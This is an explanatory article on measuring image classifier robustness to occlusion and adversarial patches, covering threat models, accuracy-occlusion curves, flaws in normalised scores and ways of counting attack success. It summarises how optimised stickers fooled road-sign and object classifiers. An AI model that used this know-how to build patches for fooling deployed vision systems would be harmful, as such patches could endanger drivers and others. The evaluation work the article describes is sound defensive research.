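# Measuring how well image classifiers withstand occlusion and adversarial patches

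## Background: classifiers, covered images and adversarial patches

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as types of road sign. A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may still fail when something covers part of the picture. This can happen by accident, as when a branch hangs in front of a sign. It can also be an attack, in which someone uses an optimisation program to find a printed pattern that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, and sticks that pattern where the camera will catch it. Researchers measure both kinds of failure in much the same way, by covering part of each test image, running the classifier and counting the errors. The counts vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the set-up of the test rather than from the classifier.

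### Scores, predictions and accuracy

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Many standard classifiers take a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and compute one score per class. Engineers usually convert these raw scores, called logits, into confidences, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

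A classifier predicts the class with the highest confidence, however narrow the lead. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed the two highest confidences for photographs of a stop sign with graffiti-like stickers. From 5 feet away, straight on, the classifier gave "Stop" 0.40 and "Speed Limit 45" 0.27, so its prediction was right. From 10 feet, it gave the same stickered sign 0.48 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.23 for "Stop", so its prediction was wrong.

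To compute accuracy, testers take images that played no part in training and whose true class they know:

accuracy = (images whose predicted class is the true class) / (all test images)

Clean accuracy is the share of images a classifier labels correctly when nothing is covered. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured it for ten classifiers on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and found values from 64.6% to 85.7%. Clean accuracy depends on both the model and the test set. One of the road-sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built scored 95.7% on its standard test set and 99.4% on 181 stop-sign photographs of their own. Some researchers, including Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) in *ImageNet-Patch*, also report how often the true class is among the five or ten highest scores. These figures are never lower than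 the same model's ordinary accuracy, so a comparison has to use the same rule for every figure.

### Leaves, a grey square and a sticker

Leaves in front of a traffic sign are natural occlusion, meaning that nobody placed them with the classifier in mind. Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, asked volunteers to photograph real street signs, some in full view and some behind trees or billboards. A model trained only on fully visible signs classified 95% of the visible signs correctly and 64% of the occluded ones, and had the most trouble when more than 50 to 60% of a sign was covered. The two groups are different photographs, so differences in light or distance may explain part of the gap. Leaves may also lower accuracy more than other covers of the same size. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are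 Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, found that covers with holes in them, such as leaves and fences, can greatly reduce classifiers' accuracy compared with people's.

A grey square is a neutral test occluder. The tester controls its exact size and position, and its content is not designed to favour any class. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across an image and recording the classifier's output to find out whether the model had located the object or relied on its surroundings. For traffic signs, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a plain opaque rectangle on 30 British signs and left between 10% and 100% of the picture visible. They tested systems that describe a sign in words, which is a looser task than classification, but the same set-up can be used to test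 classifiers. They controlled the occluded fraction, the share of the image under the rectangle, but the rectangle's position also affected the results. A rectangle that grew from the bottom edge reduced performance more gradually than one at a random position, because the informative text and symbols near the top stayed visible for longer.

Pasted squares imitate real obstructions such as branches poorly, although they are convenient. Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained models on signs with pasted squares and stripes, and the models reached only 55 to 82% on photographs of signs that were really occluded.

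An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to cause an error. The stop-sign work of Eykholt and colleagues is the best-known traffic example, although their black and white stickers formed several small regions instead of one. They optimised the stickers to make the classifier output "Speed Limit 45". The classifier recognised the sign every time without stickers, but one design caused the intended error in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

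The material covering an image does not determine whether it is an accidental occlusion or an adversarial patch. Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto five sign photographs and searched for the most harmful position, size and rotation. The search found an error in 10 of the 15 pairings of sign and leaf. The leaf is not an adversarial patch in the strict sense, because the attacker cannot repaint it, but its placement is deliberate. The result therefore does not measure how often a leaf that lands at random would cause an error.

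### The patch equation

One equation describes all of these covers when a tester pastes them into an image file:

x' = (1 - M) * x + M * p

The original image is x and the patched image is x'. The mask M is a grid of the same size, with 1 wherever the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The patch content p fills the same grid, and the star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps only the original pixels where M is 0, and the second adds only the patch pixels where M is 1.

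The patched area is the number of ones in M divided by the number of pixels in the image. Pintor and colleagues use 50 by 50 pixel patches on 224 by 224 pixel images, so their patched area is 2,500 / 50,176, or about 5%.

For a grey square, p is the same grey everywhere. For a pasted leaf, M has the outline of the leaf and p holds its photograph. Repeating a test with the same x and M but a neutral p separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. This repeat test is the occlusion control. If a classifier loses 10 points of accuracy to a grey square and 40 to an optimised pattern in the same place, the pattern accounts for the additional 30 points.

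### Few pixels, without limits

Most early research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error, studied faint changes spread over the whole image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual limit on such changes, which is that the distance between the original image x and the altered image x' must not exceed a small number ε. Under the most common distance measure, no pixel may change by more than ε. With ε set to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker may alter all 50,176 pixels by up to 8 levels each. An attacker using a patch that covers 5% of the image may alter only about 2,500 pixels, but may turn each from black to white.

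Each attacker can do things the other cannot, so protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other. Pintor and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Patches reduced these networks' accuracy about as much as that of ordinary networks, but almost never made them predict the class the attacker wanted. Patches are also the more practical attack outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a camera may fail to register very faint changes and that an attacker cannot alter the scenery behind a sign.

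*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) explains how a small patch can change the decision of ResNet-50, a widely used network that computes many local summaries of an image and averages them. Each summary draws on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the entire image, so even a small patch can affect most of them. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, patches covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of local summaries that pointed to a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final predictions were wrong. The patches also produced extremely large values for the wrong class, and a few such values strongly affect a plain average. An optimised patch thus adds evidence for a wrong class, whereas a grey square mainly removes evidence for the right one.

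### History: the printed patch of 2017

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the universal printed patch. Earlier physical attacks, such as eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition, were each made for one person or object. Brown and colleagues optimised a single round sticker over many photographs, placing it at a random position, size and rotation each time, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The sticker then worked in scenes they had never used. A standard classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker beside the banana, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they tested an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was far less effective than the optimised patterns at the same size. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not used, but only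 when it filled a large part of the picture.

### The threat model

In security research, a threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who can repaint the whole image always succeeds. The limits in the threat model are called the attacker budget, and they cover patch area, number of patches, choice of location, knowledge of the model, computation and trial runs.

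An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier predicts the class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "Speed Limit 45". Kumar and Agarwal applied the ten targeted patches of Pintor and colleagues to their classifiers, and three of the results show how much an attack's measured success can depend on which goal is used. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly with a patch in place.

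| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Prediction is the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% |

The attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 22 percentage points, but it reached its stated target on only 7% of images. Reporting only the 7% would make the model seem much safer than it is.

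The results in the table also depend on what the attacker knew. Pintor and colleagues had optimised the patches on three networks, including ResNet-18 but not ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none. A black-box attacker must either send trial images to the model or craft the patch on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The low figure for ViT-B/16 therefore applies to patches made for other models, and does not show how it would fare against patches made for it. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

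An attacker can make an image-specific patch, which only has to work on one known image, or a universal patch, which has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Universal patches, such as the toaster sticker, usually need more area. Brown and colleagues contrast their patches with an earlier untargeted, image-specific attack that fooled a classifier on most images by changing a single pixel of a 32 by 32 image, 0.1% of its area.

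In a digital test, the researcher applies the patch equation to image files. In a physical test, someone prints the patch, attaches it to an object and photographs the result. Digital tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but their results can be misleading. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared digitally pasted patches with printed ones in seven real scenes, and the results mostly agreed. In close views from a steep angle, however, a pasted patch could often succeed where the printed one almost never worked, because a pasted patch can keep facing the camera when a real one would not.

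Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using patches meant to make the cars miss a sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The cars' systems have to find a sign as well as name it, and they keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so the result does not apply directly to a classifier tested on its own.

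### What "40%" leaves open

An adversarial patch's success rate depends on where the patch is placed and how successes are counted. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, kept the pattern, its size and the classifier the same while varying the position. They put a ready-made pattern, covering about 5% of the image, on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. It caused errors on 32% of them at the best of four preset positions, 39% at random positions, and 46% when a second program placed it over the main object. The figure is 84% if the attack counts as successful on an image when any position causes an error.

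The choice of attack can matter even more. In a test on 165 infrared images, *InfraPatch* (2026) reports a success rate against the classifier CLIP of 95.2% for its own optimised patch and 9.7% for an adapted older attack. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that attack success rates "are meaningful only under a defined threat model."

So readers can't interpret the 40% without knowing the patched area, the attacker, the test conditions and the rule for counting a success. The question is whether testers can specify these precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same number, and then either give its margin of error or prove, as with certified accuracy, that no patch within the threat model could make it worse. A technical standard could ask manufacturers to report only numbers that meet these conditions.

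## Accuracy as a function of how much is occluded

An accuracy figure for occluded images applies only to the amount of occlusion tested. To measure how accuracy changes with that amount, testers cover 5% of every test image, classify all the images, and repeat with 10%, 15% and so on. Plotting accuracy against the occluded fraction f gives the accuracy-occlusion curve, A(f). A(0) is clean accuracy. At f = 1, every image is the same blank rectangle, so the classifier can be correct only by chance.

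### Summarising the curve in one number

The simplest summary is accuracy at one fixed occluded fraction, such as A(0.3). It is easy to interpret, but gives no information about lighter or heavier occlusion. The area under the curve (AUC) is the average accuracy over all occluded fractions. Dividing the AUC by clean accuracy gives the normalised area under the curve (NAUC), which is meant to show what share of its original accuracy a classifier keeps.

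Testers measure accuracy only at certain levels, so they join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the strips underneath. For n + 1 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 100%, with accuracies A_0 to A_n:

AUC = (1/n) * [sum from i = 0 to n - 1 of (A_i + A_(i+1)) / 2]

NAUC = AUC / A_0

Suppose a classifier scores 80% with nothing covered, 60% with half of each image covered and 10% with everything covered. Joining these points with straight lines splits the area under the curve (AUC) into two strips of equal width, with average heights of 70% and 35%. The AUC is therefore 52.5%, and dividing it by the 80% accuracy on uncovered images gives a normalized AUC (NAUC) of about 66%.

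The area under the accuracy-occlusion curve (AUC) weights every occlusion level equally, so accuracy at 95% occlusion counts as much as accuracy at 5%, although a road-sign camera may rarely record signs that are 95% covered. Stopping the test at 90% occlusion instead of 100% also usually raises the AUC, because it leaves out the lowest part of the curve.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, used NAUC as their main measure. Their printed formula has a small error:

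NAUC = (1/A_0) * (1/(n - 1)) * [sum from i = 0 to n - 1 of (A_i + A_(i+1)) / 2]

Steps of 5% from 0 to 100% give 21 accuracies and 20 strips. If n is 20, the sum has the right number of terms, 20, but the formula divides it by 19. A classifier whose accuracy never changed would then score 1.05, although van Woerden and colleagues define 1.0 as perfect robustness. If n is 21, the divisor is right, but the sum includes a 22nd accuracy that does not exist, so the sum should stop at n - 2. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), on how image resolution affects models that answer questions about pictures, has a similar formula with matching limits.

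The mistake may be only in the typesetting. Dividing by 19 would raise every score by about 5% and leave the ranking of models unchanged. But two laboratories that resolved the error differently would publish different numbers for the same classifier.

### Equal areas, different patterns

Van Woerden and colleagues tested versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The researchers collected about 50 photographs for each of 18 types of military vehicle and kept about 30 per type for testing. They covered each test image with grey in five patterns:

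- "slide" covers the image from left to right, like a vehicle coming out from behind a wall
- "bars" places six vertical bars at even spacing and widens them
- "grid" divides the image into a 10 by 10 grid and fills randomly chosen cells
- "rain" draws thin, nearly vertical streaks
- "snow" scatters dots 1 to 3 pixels wide.

For each pattern, they raised the occluded share of the whole image from 0 to 100% in 5% steps. They ran each evaluation once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

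One of the stronger models, PE-Core-ViT-L, had a clean accuracy of 81.0%. Its NAUC was 60.4% for snow and 62.2% for rain, but 76.7% for grid, 78.8% for slide and 81.1% for bars. The gap was widest under heavy occlusion. With about 80% of the image covered, the model's accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points to about 59% with bars, and by 60.2 points to about 21% with rain.

Wide bars leave whole strips of the vehicle intact, while fine dots interrupt every part of it. To test the effect of size directly, Kassaw and colleagues covered 25%, 50% or 75% of an image with a regular pattern of squares 1 to 16 pixels wide. Their best model, Swin, fell further below human accuracy when the squares were 4 pixels wide or less than when they were 8 pixels or more. Swin first divides an image into tiles, typically 4 by 4 pixels. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that larger occluders can fill entire tiles,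 which the model can then ignore, while finer ones contaminate nearly all of them.

The pattern also affects how large the difference between two models appears. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds its description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into squares and relates all of them to each other from the start. Both had a clean accuracy of 34.8%. Their NAUC was similar under slide, at 72.2% for the convolutional network and 74.8% for the transformer, but under snow it was 38.2% and 60.0%. Testing with slide alone would have missed most of this difference.

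### How normalising reverses a ranking

Dividing by clean accuracy could not change the order of those two models because they had the same clean accuracy, but it can change the order of models whose clean accuracies differ. The table compares two other models from the TNO study, CLIPA-ViT-L (55.6% clean accuracy) and PE-Core-ViT-B (70.5%). Multiplying each NAUC by the model's clean accuracy gives the ordinary AUC.

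| Pattern | NAUC, CLIPA-ViT-L | NAUC, PE-Core-ViT-B | AUC, CLIPA-ViT-L | AUC, PE-Core-ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 54.0% | 47.4% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Rain | 54.6% | 44.1% | 30.4% | 31.1% |
| Slide | 76.0% | 68.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| Bars | 71.9% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| Grid | 69.0% | 59.3% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| Average | 65.1% | 56.0% | 36.2% | 39.5% |

For every pattern, CLIPA-ViT-L has the higher NAUC and PE-Core-ViT-B has the higher AUC. PE-Core-ViT-B classifies more images correctly on average over all levels of occlusion, but it starts from a higher accuracy and loses a larger share of it. Someone choosing a classifier to use would normally care about the number of correct answers, so a higher NAUC is a poor reason to prefer CLIPA-ViT-L.

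Retraining shows even more clearly that a classifier's NAUC can fall while its accuracy improves or holds steady at every point on the curve. Van Woerden and colleagues trained all the layers of CLIPA-ViT-L on their vehicle photographs, which raised its clean accuracy from 55.6% to 93.3%. Under snow, the retrained model was at least about as accurate as the original at every level they tested, but its NAUC fell from 54.0% to 44.5% because the divisor had grown.

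Some declines are real, however. When the researchers retrained only the final classification layer, clean accuracy rose to 84.0% in their results table (88.0% in their abstract). With 30% of the image under snow, the retrained model scored 43.1% and the original 49.1%, so the two curves cross. The models' snow AUCs are almost equal, at about 30%. The retrained model is better in clear conditions and the original is better in moderate snow, but neither the AUC nor the NAUC shows this, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

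The problem predates NAUC. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced a score based on how much a classifier's error rate rises when effects such as noise degrade the images. By that score, the later and more accurate ResNet was less robust than AlexNet, an early deep network.

Another way to remove the influence of clean accuracy is to count only the images that a model classifies correctly before anything is hidden, as *Can't Find Waldo* does for resolution with images classified correctly before it is reduced. Every model then starts at 100%. The result differs from NAUC, which also counts images that a model gets wrong in full view but right when part of them is hidden, perhaps by luck. Each model is also scored on a different set of images, and a weak model's set may contain only easy ones.

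### The share of correct answers that is luck

A classifier gives the same answer for every image that is entirely grey. If the test contains equal numbers of images from 18 classes, that answer is right for 1 image in 18, or 5.6%. The curve therefore ends near 5.6% instead of zero, which adds to the area under it.

Dividing by clean accuracy makes the chance-level floor matter more for weak models. A classifier that fell to chance as soon as anything was covered would have a NAUC of about 16% if its clean accuracy were 34.8%, but about 6% if it were 93.3%. A model that always answers at random has the same accuracy at every level, and so a perfect NAUC of 1. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) points out this flaw in a similar ratio and compares two models' ratios only if their clean accuracies are comparable.

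The floor also depends on the number of classes. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) warns that a normalised area can mislead when comparing a two-class test, where chance accuracy is 50%, with a ten-class test, where it is 10%. A sign classifier that only separates "stop" from "not stop" could get a high NAUC just because its chance accuracy is 50%.

Testers can subtract the chance level c from both parts of the ratio:

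chance-corrected NAUC = (AUC - c) / (A_0 - c)

With the correction, a classifier that drops immediately to chance accuracy scores close to 0. The two models in the table score about 61% (CLIPA-ViT-L) and 52% (PE-Core-ViT-B). Their order is still reversed, so chance accuracy explains little of the reversal.

### Missing information and distraction

All the TNO patterns were grey, but real obstructions have textures. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) examined the effect of texture using photographs of 196 kinds of car. The researchers covered parts of the photographs with irregular, cloud-like masks, filled either with plain grey or with smoke, vegetation or rubble cut out of real photographs. They then ran a classifier that had never trained on occluded images.

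Each fill produced a different curve, with vegetation and rubble reducing accuracy more than smoke and grey. A given mask hides the same part of the car whatever fills it, so missing information cannot explain the difference. The texture itself must interfere with the classification, an effect that Gijzen and colleagues call distraction. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifier support this. Under grey masks, these regions stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car, while under vegetation and rubble they often moved onto the occluder.

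As in the occlusion control for patches, subtracting the loss under grey from the loss under a texture leaves the part due to distraction.

Gijzen and colleagues also tried to remove the distraction. Their program locates the occluder, paints it grey, estimates how much of the image it covers, and passes the result to a classifier trained for that amount of occlusion. This raised the AUC by 23.7 points over a classifier trained only on unoccluded cars, and by 18.5 points over one trained on cars behind vegetation. Painting over the occluder cannot restore the hidden parts of a car, so any gain from that step must come from reducing distraction. But the total gains also include the benefit of the specialised classifiers, so they do not measure the effect of distraction alone. Locating the occluder became harder as it grew. For rubble, the program's score on a standard detection measure, where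 guessing scores 50, fell from 94 with 20% of the image covered to 58 with 80% covered.

### Grey and black are not neutral

Flat grey or black squares remove information from a photograph, but they can also push a classifier towards certain answers, because most classifiers train on photographs that don't look like this. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. The assumption behind a comparison with grey, that grey only removes information, is therefore only partly true.

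In one study, researchers blacked out more and more 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which make some sense as descriptions of black squares on a picture. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important regions first, which suggests that the squares themselves did more harm than the loss of the content they covered. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave much the same result. Blurring reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals some of its content.

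Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they process an image as a set of separate squares. A tester can delete some squares without replacing them, which comes close to measuring the effect of missing information alone. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed spread across the classes and often did not change, even when large parts of the image were missing. The method does not work for convolutional networks, which need a complete rectangular image. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their squares blacked out reduced its bias considerably, but a tester who does this is no longer measuring the original classifier.

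Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class with and without masking. If p_c is the share of clean images assigned to class c, and q_c the share of masked images, then

bias = sum over all classes c of q_c * log(q_c / p_c)

The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are the same, and it grows as masking moves predictions towards particular classes. In brain scans, black squares pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Sridhar and colleagues corrected much of this bias without retraining the classifier, by adding a simple layer that adjusts its output scores. The correction also improved accuracy at every level of masking. Some of the accuracy lost under black squares therefore came from a predictable skew in the scores rather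 than from missing information.

The effect of the occluder's colour also differs between models. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) laid stripes over 80 photographs, using black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. Most of the vision transformers did worst with scene colours, although the differences were small. A report should therefore state the fill colour, including for the grey squares used as an occlusion control in patch tests.

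### Real occluders and human viewers

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since nobody can identify a completely hidden object. Human accuracy gives a rough idea of how much loss to expect. Kassaw and colleagues built the IRUO benchmark from 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, cut from videos in which objects really block each other. They sorted the images into three levels: no occlusion, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden. Twenty people each classified 200 images, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same images.

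| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, best version | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |

People lost almost 15 points between the first level and the last, and Swin lost about 17, so most of Swin's loss may reflect how hard the images were. The table also shows another way ratios can mislead. ViT-B kept 91% of its clean accuracy at the highest level and people kept 84%, yet people were far more accurate at every level. On the much larger full test set ViT-B kept only 60%, so the ratio also depends heavily on the choice of images.

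IRUO also allows a comparison between real and pasted occluders. When more than half of the object was hidden, the best version of Swin scored 59.7% with real occluders and 78.9% with black boxes, while ViT-B scored 47.7% with real occluders and 25.8% with black boxes. Tests with pasted boxes can therefore greatly overstate or understate a classifier's accuracy under real occlusion. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the images with real occluders come from different and often more crowded scenes, and the amount hidden can vary within each occlusion level.

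The ranking of models was more stable than their accuracy. Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 combinations of model and training method under real occluders and five kinds of pasted ones, and a statistical test showed that the rankings agreed far more than random ones would. Pasted occluders may therefore be good enough to identify clearly better models, but they do not show how accurate a model will be outdoors.

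The models in IRUO date from 2021 or earlier, so the small gap it found between people and machines applies to models of that period. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, made 1,365 images to test whether chatbots that accept pictures can answer questions about occlusion, which is a different task from classification. King and colleagues showed 165 people their striped photographs for 150 milliseconds each and asked whether the next picture showed the same kind of object. Accuracy was 93.0% without stripes, 87.4% with black ones and 85.5% with scene-coloured ones. People therefore did worst with scene-coloured stripes, whereas the older convolutional networks did worst with black ones.

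### A small object in a large image

The TNO study and *OASIC* measure occlusion as the share of the image that is covered, while IRUO measures it as the share of the object that is hidden. The two measures can differ greatly when the object is small.

A road sign of 50 by 50 pixels fills 5% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A grey square of the same size also covers 5% of the image, whether it hides all of the sign or none of it. In general, if an object fills a share s of the image and a cover fills a share f, the cover can hide up to f / s of the object, with a limit of 100%. If the object fills half of the image, as in the photographs that King and colleagues chose, a 5% cover can hide at most 10% of it.

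Placing the square at random does not solve the problem. If the sign is in the centre and every position of the square within the image is equally likely, the square misses the sign in 68% of positions. It hides more than half of the sign in only 5% of them, and the whole sign in one position out of 30,625. The resulting accuracy averages over many images in which the sign is fully visible and a few in which it is almost entirely hidden. A classifier could score well at "5% occlusion" while failing whenever the square covers the sign. Fine snow over 5% of the image would instead hide about 5% of nearly every sign.

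For small objects the horizontal axis should therefore show the object fraction:

object fraction = (covered pixels that lie on the object) / (all pixels of the object)

This requires an outline of the object in every test image. A bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object, is quicker to draw and can be used instead. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a test in which a black rectangle covers from 0 to 80% of this box in steps of 10%. The task was to estimate which way an object faces, so the accuracies do not apply to classification, but the shape of the curve is informative. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.8% as the covered share rose from 0 to 40%, then fell to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. If the test had used the fraction of the image covered, objects of different sizes would have reached the steep part of the curve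 at different points, and averaging over them would have blurred it.

The object fraction also has a limitation, which is that it ignores how much of the background is covered. Covering everything except the sign gives an object fraction of 0 and an image fraction of 95%. Accuracy could still fall, because the surroundings are missing and because so much grey is unlike the training images. Reporting both fractions and the size of the object distinguishes this case from one in which the sign itself is hidden.

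## Counting a successful attack

Studies of occlusion usually report accuracy, while studies of adversarial patches usually report an attack success rate. Researchers disagree about which errors count as successes and which images belong in the denominator, so a single experiment can give several correctly calculated success rates.

### One experiment, six numbers

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on the same 1,000 images three times: uncovered, with a grey patch, and with an adversarial patch of the same size in the same place. The classifier is right on 800 of the uncovered images. It is still right on 700 of those 800 with the grey patch, and on 350 of those 700 with the adversarial patch. For simplicity, assume that the classifier also gets an image wrong in the next run if it got it wrong in the previous one.

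With the adversarial patch in place, the classifier makes 650 errors. It misclassifies 200 of these images even when they are uncovered, another 100 when anything covers part of them, and the remaining 350 only when the adversarial pattern is present. The measures below differ mainly in how they count the first two groups.

For each image i, let c_i be 1 if the classifier is right with nothing covered and 0 if it is wrong. Let g_i be the same for the grey patch and a_i for the adversarial patch, and let N be the number of images. Then:

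robust accuracy = (sum of a_i) / N

untargeted success, all images = (sum of (1 - a_i)) / N

untargeted success, clean-correct images = (sum of c_i * (1 - a_i)) / (sum of c_i)

attack gain = (sum of (1 - a_i)) / N - (sum of (1 - c_i)) / N

attack gain over grey = (sum of (1 - a_i)) / N - (sum of (1 - g_i)) / N

conditional success = (sum of g_i * (1 - a_i)) / (sum of g_i)

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
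|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 350 / 1,000 | 35% | How often is the classifier right when the patch is there? |
| Untargeted success, all images | 650 / 1,000 | 65% | How often is it wrong when the patch is there, for any reason? |
| Untargeted success, clean-correct images | 450 / 800 | 56% | How many correct answers does the patch destroy? |
| Attack gain | 65% - 20% | 45 points | How many errors does the patch add? |
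| Attack gain over grey | 65% - 30% | 35 points | How many errors does the pattern add to those of a blank cover? |
| Conditional success | 350 / 700 | 50% | How often does the pattern break an image that a blank cover does not? |

The success rate over all images is 100% minus robust accuracy, as *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) points out. It helps predict how a system will perform under attack, but it counts the classifier's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. In the example, an attacker who did nothing would score 20%. Kimhi and colleagues exclude those mistakes by measuring success only over the images the classifier gets right without an attack.

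Attack gain subtracts the errors that occur without the adversarial patch. Yuan and Zhang use this measure because a difficult camera angle can cause errors even with no patch in the scene. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, attack gain equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Their baseline is the scene without a patch, which gives a gain of 45 points in the example. Using a grey patch as the baseline gives 35. A published attack gain is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states the baseline.

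Targeted success needs one more count. Let t_i be 1 if the classifier gives the attacker's class when the patch is there, and let e_i be 1 if the image is eligible:

targeted success = (sum of e_i * t_i) / (sum of e_i)

If the eligible images are the 800 that the classifier labels correctly without the patch, and it assigns 240 of them to the attacker's class once the patch is added, targeted success is 30%. Images whose true class is the attacker's should not be eligible, because even a perfect classifier unaffected by the patch would assign them to that class. In a test with ten equally common classes, they would make up 10% of the images. Pintor and colleagues divide by all test images, which makes little difference with 1,000 classes but would matter with only a few classes of road signs.

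### The argument for an occlusion control

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) introduced conditional success to measure patch attacks on models that find a person in a photograph and draw a box around them. The researchers optimised a separate patch against each of eleven models and pasted it over the centre of the person. An attack succeeded if no box the model drew overlapped the true one by at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. The measure is conditional because it counts only images on which the model found the person with a grey patch in the same place.

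Their case for the grey patch can be set out in four steps:

1. Covering part of an object can cause an error, whatever is printed on the cover.
2. An ordinary success rate counts such errors as the work of the adversarial pattern.
3. A grey patch of the same size and position hides the same pixels without the pattern.
4. If a model is right with the grey patch and wrong with the adversarial one, the pattern caused the error.

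There is good evidence that covering part of an image can by itself cause many classifier errors. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes moving a single blank mask, covering 8 or 9% of the image, over photographs of traffic signs. At the border, the mask lowered accuracy by about 3%, but over the centre it raised the error to between 50 and 59%. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the mask hides the digits. By the all-images measure, a blank sticker in the middle of the sign would count as an attack with a success rate above 50%.

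An ordinary success rate can be badly inflated when the patch sits on the object. Kimhi and colleagues used a rule to find such a position for their patch, and they report no result for a neutral patch there. Some of the rule's advantage over random placement may come from hiding more of the object.

The correction matters less for very small patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, divided images into 196 squares and compared ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur, with adversarial content. Corrupting four squares, about 2% of the image, hardly affected either ResNet-50 or DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size. Four adversarial squares fooled ResNet-50 on 87.2% of images and DeiT-small on all of them. Corruption is a milder control than grey because it leaves some of the content visible, but this explains little of such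 a large difference.

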